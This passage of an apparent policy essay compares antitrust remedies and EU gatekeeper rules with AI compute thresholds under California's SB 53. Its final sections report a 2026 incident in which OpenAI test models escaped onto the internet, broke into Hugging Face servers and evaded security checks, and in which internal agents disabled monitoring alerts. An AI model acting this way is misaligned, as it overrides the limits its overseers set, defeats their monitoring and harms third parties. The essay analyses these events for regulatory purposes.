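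Judge Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals on September 2, 2026, and accepted most of the conduct remedies (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Her opinion, unsealed two weeks later, called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), a critical account, describes Judge Brinkema's reasons for not ordering a breakup. She thought that a breakup would be too complex and that data sharing and interoperability would achieve the same result. She agreed with Google that courts do not use divestiture in tying cases. She criticised the plaintiffs for not having a buyer ready, although potential buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. She also thought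 that AI might threaten the stability and growth of website advertising, though she acknowledged that it had affected advertising technology less than search.

Timing may also have mattered. At closing arguments, Brinkema said that conduct remedies could go ahead during an appeal, while a divestiture would most likely be harder to enforce, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. If an appeal took two years, a conduct order would have two years to work before a sale could begin.

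Google must now let competing exchanges work with DFP on the same terms as AdX and give them real-time data from both products. Publishers no longer have to use AdX to reach advertisers who buy through Google's main buying tool. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee the order. It lasts six years, though the plaintiffs wanted fifteen, and contains almost no protection against retaliation. Live Nation's record suggests this gap could matter, because publishers that depend on Google may be as reluctant to complain as concert venues were.

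Constantin (2026) points out in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission looked at much the same conduct and took the view that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem. The Commission worried about the conflict of interest that comes from owning both sides of an auction, the same problem that arose with the railways. Brinkema did not think that removing an incentive to break the law again was enough to justify a structural remedy.

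Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that neither Google remedy matches the severity of the offence. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The Justice Department was more positive about the advertising ruling but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. By October, publishers with their own lawsuit in New York were trying to stop Google from using its appeal to delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

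### When uncertainty favours a conduct order

A simple model shows why both judges gave weight to AI. Suppose a monopoly does harm worth B a year and would last another T years. A conduct order prevents a fraction f of the harm, while a breakup prevents all of it but costs K. There is also a probability q that new technology ends the monopoly at once, whatever the judge does. The breakup is the better choice only if

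(1 − q) × (1 − f) × B × T > K.

If the monopoly causes $4 billion of harm a year for six years and the conduct order prevents half of it, the breakup would prevent an expected further $12 billion × (1 − q), where q is the probability that AI ends the monopoly anyway. At a cost of $8 billion, the breakup is worthwhile only if q is below one third. On these figures, a judge who thinks AI has an even chance of ending the monopoly should choose the conduct order.

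The answer depends just as much on f. If the conduct order prevents only 20% of the harm, the breakup is worthwhile as long as q is below about 58%. The plaintiffs in the advertising case offered evidence on this point, arguing that Google had invented new tactics whenever it dropped an old one and had violated remedies that other countries' authorities imposed for the same practices. By Montoya's account, Brinkema gave this evidence little weight. That is a stronger reason to criticize her ruling than her caution about AI, which was reasonable.

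This approach is based on the assumption that waiting too long does less harm than acting too soon. Mehta could let Google's payments continue because he could ban them later, with only some years of competition lost. But if a regulator decides not to require strong security for an AI model and someone steals the model, requiring it later will not undo the theft. When harm cannot be reversed, uncertainty is a reason to act earlier.

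### Meta and a market that changed before judgment

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which the agency said had eliminated future competitors. It defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta's main competitor was Snapchat.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case in November 2025. By then, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, much as they did on TikTok and YouTube. Once Boasberg counted TikTok as a competitor, Meta's market share was too small to prove a monopoly. Proof of an earlier monopoly would not have been enough, because the statute the FTC sued under applies only to a company that "is violating,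 or is about to violate" the law.

The FTC has appealed in its case against Meta. In August 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce and others urged the appeals court not to revive the case and disputed the FTC's account of the market and of the agency's power to sue, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

Under Boasberg's rule, a company could break the law for years and escape a remedy because its case took so long. But separating Instagram thirteen years after the purchase might have been a costly answer to a problem that TikTok had already reduced. A structural remedy would have cost least in 2012, when the FTC reviewed the Instagram deal and let it close. The agency could not have known then how large Instagram would become, and AI regulators face similar uncertainty about new models.

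### Years to a remedy

These cases were slow, but not unusually slow by the standards of antitrust.

| Case | Complaint | Remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | May 1911: Supreme Court upheld the breakup | 4.5 |
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1984: breakup took effect | 9.1 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002: court approved the conduct decree | 4.5 |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025: court decided on conduct remedies | 4.9 |
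| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026: court decided on conduct remedies | 3.6 |

The dates for the two Google cases do not allow for appeals, which could still change the outcome.

AI developers release new models much faster than courts resolve major antitrust cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, then introduced Mythos in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June. Counting only these models, Anthropic averaged about one every three months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and had reached GPT-5.6 by the following summer. At Anthropic's rate, a developer would release about 18 models during a case as long as Microsoft's and 36 during one as long as AT&T's.

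Litigation is less hopeless than the comparison suggests, because a court order does not have to concern a particular model. Mehta's judgment covers AI products that Google has not yet invented, as long as they answer general questions. A lawsuit over how a developer tests or secures its models could likewise remain useful after the model that prompted it is no longer in use, although a lawsuit about one model's properties probably would not.

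Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), which presents its writers' views and not those of the economics consultancy, argues that investigations after the fact can be timely, particularly if authorities use interim measures. It adds that early rules have their own risks, and that neither approach worked well in the first generation of digital markets.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, is the closest existing parallel to a compute threshold. It lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems. The European Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if it provides one of these services and is large enough. The company then has six months to comply with a list of duties. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove that the company abused its power.

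The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

- It had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and at least 10,000 business users there a year.
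- The service reached both user figures in each of the last three financial years.

The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the tests, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The EU AI Act has a similar design.

| | Digital Markets Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Company's size and number of users | Model's training compute |
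| Time above the threshold | Three financial years for user numbers | None |
| Deadline to notify | Two months | Two weeks |
| Designation below the threshold | After a market investigation, which should take about a year | By Commission decision, sometimes after an alert from scientists |
| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

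The Commission has used its discretion both to exclude services and to include them. In February 2024 it accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing should not be designated, although both met the numerical tests. Two months later it designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had fewer than the required 45 million users but about eleven times the required number of business users.

A company that contests the presumption that it is a gatekeeper needs evidence that clearly calls the presumption into question. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms, but an EU court rejected these arguments in July 2024. TikTok's success had made ByteDance a gatekeeper alongside Meta under the EU rules, while in Washington it helped Meta win by showing that Meta had strong competition.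 A trigger based on size can cover two competitors at once, whereas a monopoly case requires proof that one of them dominates.

The three-year test makes the Act slow to reach new services. If a service of a listed kind passed the user thresholds in January 2024 and stayed above them, the presumption would apply only from early 2027, and the Act's duties might not begin until late that year. The Commission can act sooner against a company that is about to become entrenched, but only after an investigation. If a compute threshold had a three-year qualifying period, most models would be obsolete before it applied to them.

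The Commission has so far fined three companies under the Act. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) gives the amounts.

| Date | Company | Violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | Stopped apps from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta | Made users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising | €200 million |
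| July 2026 | Google | Stopped apps from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere | €430 million |
| July 2026 | Google | Favoured its own services in search results | €460 million |

The Commission opened all these investigations in March 2024. The Apple and Meta decisions took 13 months and the Google decision took 28. An earlier EU case about Google favouring its own shopping service took more than six and a half years to reach a decision, so removing the need to prove dominance and harm probably saved much time. But at the recent pace, a developer could still release nine models in 28 months. The Commission can immediately identify which companies the law covers by their size, but it still has to investigate whether they complied.

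Google's €890 million fine (about $1 billion) was about a quarter of 1% of its parent Alphabet's 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion. The penalties for continuing are a stronger deterrent. Google had 60 days to end both practices, after which the Commission could charge it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it failed to comply. Based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue, that is up to about $55 million a day, which would exceed the original fine in less than three weeks. *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU imposed the fine while facing the prospect of new American tariffs. Five of the first six gatekeepers were American, and a European compute threshold is also likely to fall heavily on American companies, so its enforcement could meet similar pressure.

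The parallel is weaker for the duties themselves. Many of the Act's rules came from earlier antitrust cases. The ban on self-preferencing, for instance, followed the Google Shopping case, so its drafters knew what the harmful conduct looked like. Drafters of frontier AI laws have had few incidents to learn from. User numbers also closely track the Act's concern, since a platform becomes a gatekeeper largely because so many people use it, while training compute is only loosely related to danger.

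The Act also allows a structural remedy for repeated non-compliance. If the Commission issues at least three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, it can investigate the gatekeeper for systematic non-compliance and order a breakup if the gatekeeper has also kept or strengthened its position. Mehta refused to include a similar threat in the Google judgment because nobody had given him evidence for it, whereas European legislators could write one into the law without showing that any particular company should be broken up.

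## Whether firms stay below a legal threshold

Critics of legal thresholds often predict that companies will stay just below them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", which would tempt developers to keep their models slightly under 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. But a model can also fall below a compute threshold unintentionally, because its developer has found a way to train it with less compute. Legislators need to know which is happening, since a rule against evasion does not address gains in training efficiency. There is good evidence of avoidance in merger control, while the evidence on frontier AI so far points mostly to efficiency gains.

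### What happened when small mergers became exempt

*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* explains that in 2001 the minimum size of deal that merging companies had to report to the US antitrust agencies rose from $15 million to $50 million. Companies reported 4,926 deals in fiscal year 2000 and 1,187 in fiscal year 2002, according to the agencies' annual reports. A merger boom was ending at the same time, so the new threshold accounts for only part of the fall.

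Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to find out whether companies behave differently when nobody reviews their deals. The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the deals that became exempt in 2001 with larger deals that companies still had to report. Suppose mergers between competitors rose from 100 to 110 a year in the exempt group and fell from 100 to 80 in the other. If the economic slump affected both groups alike, the exemption added about 30 mergers a year. (These numbers are invented.)

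Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the rise to companies responding to the lack of scrutiny. A deal that would have worried them in 2000 was now unlikely to attract attention, so they did not have to disguise anything or lower the price.

Small mergers that harmed competition were still illegal, and the agencies could sue over them even if nobody had to report them. But the agencies seldom looked at deals they had not heard about in advance.

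More mergers between competitors do not necessarily mean higher prices, as Stapp (2019) points out in the title of *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Wollmann's later work on American dialysis clinics partly answers this objection. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers in that industry concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced about $2 billion in benefits. Small mergers are especially likely to do harm in dialysis because patients need treatment several times a week and cannot travel far, so even a tiny deal can remove the only local competitor.

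*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* finds that buyers and their competitors both earn higher abnormal stock returns after mergers below the threshold than after other mergers. If a merger only made the buyer more efficient, its competitors' share prices should usually fall. Their gains suggest that investors expect firms across the market to raise prices.

None of this shows that companies adjust deals to stay below the threshold. To test for this, researchers look for bunching, an unusual number of deals just below it. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, who introduced their work in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), later reported about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification threshold. Those deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to assign a low value.

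The best-known study of this kind, *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, followed drug projects after another company bought their developer. Projects that overlapped with one of the buyer's own products were less likely to continue, especially where the buyer faced little competition. The study estimates that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample, the buyer aimed to shut down a future competitor. These acquisitions were disproportionately common just below the threshold for review, so a deal that falls below a threshold is not necessarily harmless.

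### AI deals that avoided the definition of a merger

Some large technology companies have obtained much of what they wanted from AI start-ups without buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, including its chief executive, and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI that August for a reported $2.7 billion. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, in non-voting shares, and hired its chief executive.

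These deals were well above the size threshold for review. But the HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares and assets. An employee who changes jobs is not an asset, and a licence usually isn't one either if the seller can still license others. A buyer of non-voting shares generally does not have to file until it converts them into voting shares.

It is unclear how far Microsoft structured its deal with Inflection to avoid merger review. Microsoft may have wanted Inflection's researchers more than its chatbot, and hiring people is quicker than buying a company even when no regulator objects. In September 2024 the British competition authority decided, without needing to establish Microsoft's motive, that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger it could review, and then cleared the deal. The British test is whether two businesses have in substance come under common control,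 which is harder to plan around than a list of what the buyer may acquire.

AI statutes also rely on definitions that a company could work around without changing its compute total. For example, a legislature has to decide who "trained" a model when one company supplied the base model and another finished training it.

### Most Claude models of 2026 were below the American threshold

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power goes into the company's Claude models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic trained most of the models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of them used considerably less. McCandlish's statement quickly set off a debate among researchers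 and policy specialists, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the main training run. That makes it close to what SB 53 counts. "Most" still allows exceptions, and a reply to the same post points out that Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10^26 operations. An estimate in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at about 10^27, assuming that Anthropic ran the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% of their rated speed. This estimates what the hardware could do, and only Anthropic knows how much computation it actually used.

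On the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes about 16,000 H100s for three months. In the post, backslashN worries that this is bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a cluster too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

The disclosure matters less for Anthropic's legal position than it first appears, because a single model above the threshold brings a company under SB 53. If Mythos qualifies, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework however small its other models are. But some duties apply model by model, and those would not cover most 2026 Claude models. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

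The threshold can also treat equally capable models differently. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. If Anthropic needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and a competitor needed 1.5 × 10^26 to train one equally good at finding software flaws, SB 53 would treat only the competitor's as a frontier model, even though both would be equally useful to a hacker.

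McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects them to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. This supports McCandlish's view only indirectly, because reasoning models need a lot of reinforcement learning, which takes compute.

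### Telling avoidance from efficiency

A rough model shows when a developer would shrink a training run to escape the law. Assume that its revenue rises by the same amount every time it doubles its compute, while the cost of compute rises in proportion. Profit is then

a × ln C − p × C

where C is compute, p is its price and a measures how much customers value a better model. Let x be the size of the developer's most profitable run, as a multiple of the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. Stopping there instead of continuing to x times that amount reduces profit, in millions of dollars, by

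70 × (x ln x − x + 1).

| Most profitable run, as a multiple of 10^26 FLOP | Profit lost by stopping at 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | $1.3 million |
| 1.4 | $5 million |
| 2 | $27 million |
| 5 | $283 million |
| 10 | $982 million |

If crossing the threshold costs a developer $5 million in compliance, it will stop at the threshold only if it would otherwise have exceeded it by 40% or less. Cutting a run slightly loses little money because the last few operations earn barely more than they cost, but cutting it by half loses a lot. A law that delayed every release by months could easily cost a developer $283 million, and then even a developer that wanted to use five times the threshold would stop at 10^26 operations. Light duties above a threshold therefore discourage avoidance, which is another reason to attach only inexpensive requirements to a crude trigger, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

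The model also predicts that, with compliance costs of $5 million, avoidance would make AI models cluster just below 10^26 FLOP, with few between that point and 1.4 × 10^26. Merger researchers could look for this pattern because deal values are often public, but outsiders cannot do the same for AI models because developers usually keep their compute totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much had a downside for Anthropic.

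What he published doesn't look like bunching. A developer that wanted to escape SB 53 while giving up as little compute as possible would use 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, not considerably less than 10^26. The pattern also began before California passed SB 53. According to a note that Willison quotes, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that its Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The 2023 executive order, by then revoked, had required little more than reporting, so avoiding it would have been a weak reason to build a worse model.

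Anthropic added at the time that its future models would be much bigger. Less than two years later, most of its new models were still below the threshold. The company seems to have underestimated how much progress it would make through better methods, and legislators in 2025 could hardly have been expected to predict this more accurately. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold.

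Anthropic also wants a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would bring more of its own models under the law. A company that was deliberately keeping its models below 10^26 would be unlikely to ask for this. Anthropic's statement does not rule out avoidance by other developers, or by Anthropic in future if the duties become heavier.

### What California and the EU count

A model can gain abilities in several ways that a compute total records only partly, and the statutes treat these differently. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications" to a model, according to the text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The EU's recital covers work before deployment meant to improve the model.

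| Source of extra capability | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms or training data | Ignores the improvement, so the total falls | Same |
| Distillation from a larger model | Counts the small model's training but does not mention the larger model's | Also counts the computing that produces synthetic training data |
| Building on an existing model | Counts the original run and later changes | Counts the original run and fine-tuning |
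| More computation at run time | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Training spread over many sites | Counts all of it | Counts all of it |

Most of these practices are ordinary engineering. Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and would do so even if no law mentioned compute. Spreading a run over many sites is different because it doesn't change the total compute and only makes it harder to check. A cloud company that handles one-tenth of a 2 × 10^26 run sees 2 × 10^25, which looks like a model well below the American threshold.

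The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Covering distilled models closes an obvious gap, but it requires a regulator to know which model was distilled from which. That is difficult when a developer has trained on text from the internet, some of which other companies' models generated.

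Reuse creates a less obvious problem in California. SB 53 counts all the compute that went into a model, but it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one company trains and releases a model using 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP makes the result a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26, so on a literal reading of the law the model has no frontier developer.

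The same reading might let a corporate group divide the work between two subsidiaries. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies, but its definition of a frontier developer does not expressly combine their compute. A court might well treat the subsidiaries as one developer anyway, particularly if nobody could give a reason for the split other than staying below the threshold.

The EU handles this better. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the example it uses half, so the second company would have its own duties. The first company would already have had duties, since 8 × 10^25 is eight times the EU threshold.

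A similar question arises with successive versions of a model. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model and then releases three versions, using another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning for each. If each version starts from the previous one, the third totals 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and crosses California's threshold. If all three start from the base model, each totals only 8 × 10^25. A developer might have good technical reasons for either method, and an outsider would struggle to tell which one it had used.

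### How drafters can close the gaps

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. At Ball's estimate of a fivefold improvement in efficiency each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 after about 17 months. If efficiency improves threefold a year instead, it takes about 25 months. Anthropic's lower threshold would delay the problem for a year or two, but it would cover more harmless models in the meantime. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the value of SB 53 depends on whether the state keeps updating its definition of the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, regulating relatively benign models unnecessarily.

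Lowering a threshold can also give developers more reason to stay under it. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so $5 million in compliance costs is large by comparison. In the model above, a developer would limit its run to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP if its most profitable run was up to 2.4 times that size, compared with 1.4 times for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A revenue test mostly avoids this problem, because a company with $500 million in revenue is unlikely to build a weaker flagship model to save $5 million.

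Anti-avoidance clauses deal with deliberate splitting. The rules under the HSR Act tell the agencies to disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and to look at the substance of the deal. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to divide up its services to stay below the Act's numerical thresholds. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no comparable wording. A legislature could require regulators to combine the compute of affiliated companies, and of successive runs that contribute to the same model, and to disregard any division of the work that has no plausible purpose except avoiding the threshold.

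A clause against deliberate avoidance of the threshold requires evidence of purpose, which companies seldom write down. It also would not affect a developer that stays below the threshold because its training is efficient. Anthropic, for example, did not choose its training methods to escape SB 53. On present evidence, the clause would fix deliberate avoidance, which is the smaller of the two problems.

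A broader rule would count a developer's total compute. A company that trains five models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each has used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, before counting the experiments that led to them. McCandlish argues that policy should not look only at the size of single training runs. A total is much harder to reduce by redesigning one model, but it would also catch a retailer that trains many small systems to predict demand, so a drafter would have to exclude narrow models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do for spending.

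According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a California bill from December 2026 would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories instead of setting a fixed threshold. It would limit the share of computing they can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Five laboratories would always be covered, however efficient they all became, but a sixth could be just as dangerous. The cap would also give laboratories a reason to describe their self-improvement experiments as something else.

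A threshold could instead use a measure closer to capability than compute is. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they understood and could monitor their models well enough. A loss threshold would catch a developer whose better algorithms let it reach a low loss while staying below a compute threshold. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A laboratory could stop just short of the limit and put more effort into that stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other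 safeguards.

Designation powers let a regulator cover a model that falls below every numerical threshold. The European Commission has this power under the AI Act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the California State Assembly (2025) described the department's role as offering guidance to the legislature. The power must be explicit. The European Commission tried to review the gene-sequencing firm Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company, although the deal fell below the EU and national merger thresholds. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that the Commission had no authority to review the deal.

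Regulators may not use a power even when the law grants it explicitly. American agencies could still challenge the small mergers that Wollmann studied after companies no longer had to report them, but their investigations of the newly exempt deals nearly stopped. A regulator that can designate small models but receives no information about them would probably investigate few of them. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) notes that the FTC partly overcame this problem for technology companies by ordering them to disclose past deals that they had not needed to report. An AI regulator could similarly require large developers to list the compute total and a few test results for every model they release, including models below the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such a list would have changed the debate about the 10^26 threshold well before December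 2026.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. It does worse on the third than its supporters expected, since outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute totals until a co-founder corrected them. The criteria favour compute over capability tests, which are more complicated and are run later, although the review's stated aim is a definition that covers models at the frontier.

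A separate state report in November 2026 recommends baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). If the baseline applied to every company, no developer could escape it by using less compute. It would also bind thousands of small companies that the compute and revenue tests were meant to spare, so the legislature would probably have to keep the baseline light and would still need a threshold for the heavier duties.

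## Whether a harm trigger acts in time: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but they injured nobody.

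California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but the breach was not among the incidents it requires developers to report. A lawsuit followed four months later under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to any company.

### When each company found out

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The date of the June alert comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face gives its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

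| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models in testing reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes the tests |
| July 10–12 | The models break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it detected an intrusion earlier in the week |
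| July 19 | OpenAI's own monitoring flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the Hugging Face breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

At least 40 days passed between the first warning and the break-in. OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May.

California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, while OpenAI credits its own alert of July 19. Both accounts may be partly right. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the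 same incident. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face on July 16 whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

For those four days, Hugging Face could not have named a defendant because it did not know which model the attacker had used, though it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. One of Shavell's conditions for relying on lawsuits is that the responsible party is unlikely to escape being sued. In this case, meeting that condition depended largely on OpenAI coming forward.

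### Why SB 53 required no report

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts four kinds of event:

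- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their modification or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

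"Loss of control" describes the July breach well, but that clause does not apply because nobody died or was injured. The clause on catastrophic risk does not apply either, because the harm was far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's models did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evade their developer's control, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists both among the ways a model might cause such harm.

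KQED mentioned the harm requirement but also reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. If the models had injured someone during the test, OpenAI would have had to report it, provided they were frontier models under the statute.

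OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not show whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. If it used fewer, SB 53 did not require a report on it. But even if the model had been trained with ten times the threshold, the breach would have fallen outside the loss-of-control clause, because nobody was hurt. McCandlish may therefore be right that the threshold left the breach unregulated, but the threshold may not be the main reason. California's annual review of the threshold would not close the gap, because the statute asks for recommendations on which developers and models count as frontier, not on what counts as an incident.

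The harm requirement therefore kept the breach out of the three clauses that depend on harm. It is less clear whether the deception clause applied. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, found that the models had evaded automated security checks at both companies. Evading a check does not always involve deceiving the developer, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Still, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which makes it harder to argue that the risk was unchanged. The state's position was that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

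A later discovery fits the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These agents were in ordinary internal use, so the exclusion for tests would probably not apply. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

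### Definitions elsewhere

Earlier bills in California and New York defined reportable incidents in terms that would probably have covered the breach. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting without a user's request. New York's legislature used a very similar definition in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, but moved much closer to the wording California had enacted in the amendments of March 2026.

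| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably, if the model was large enough |
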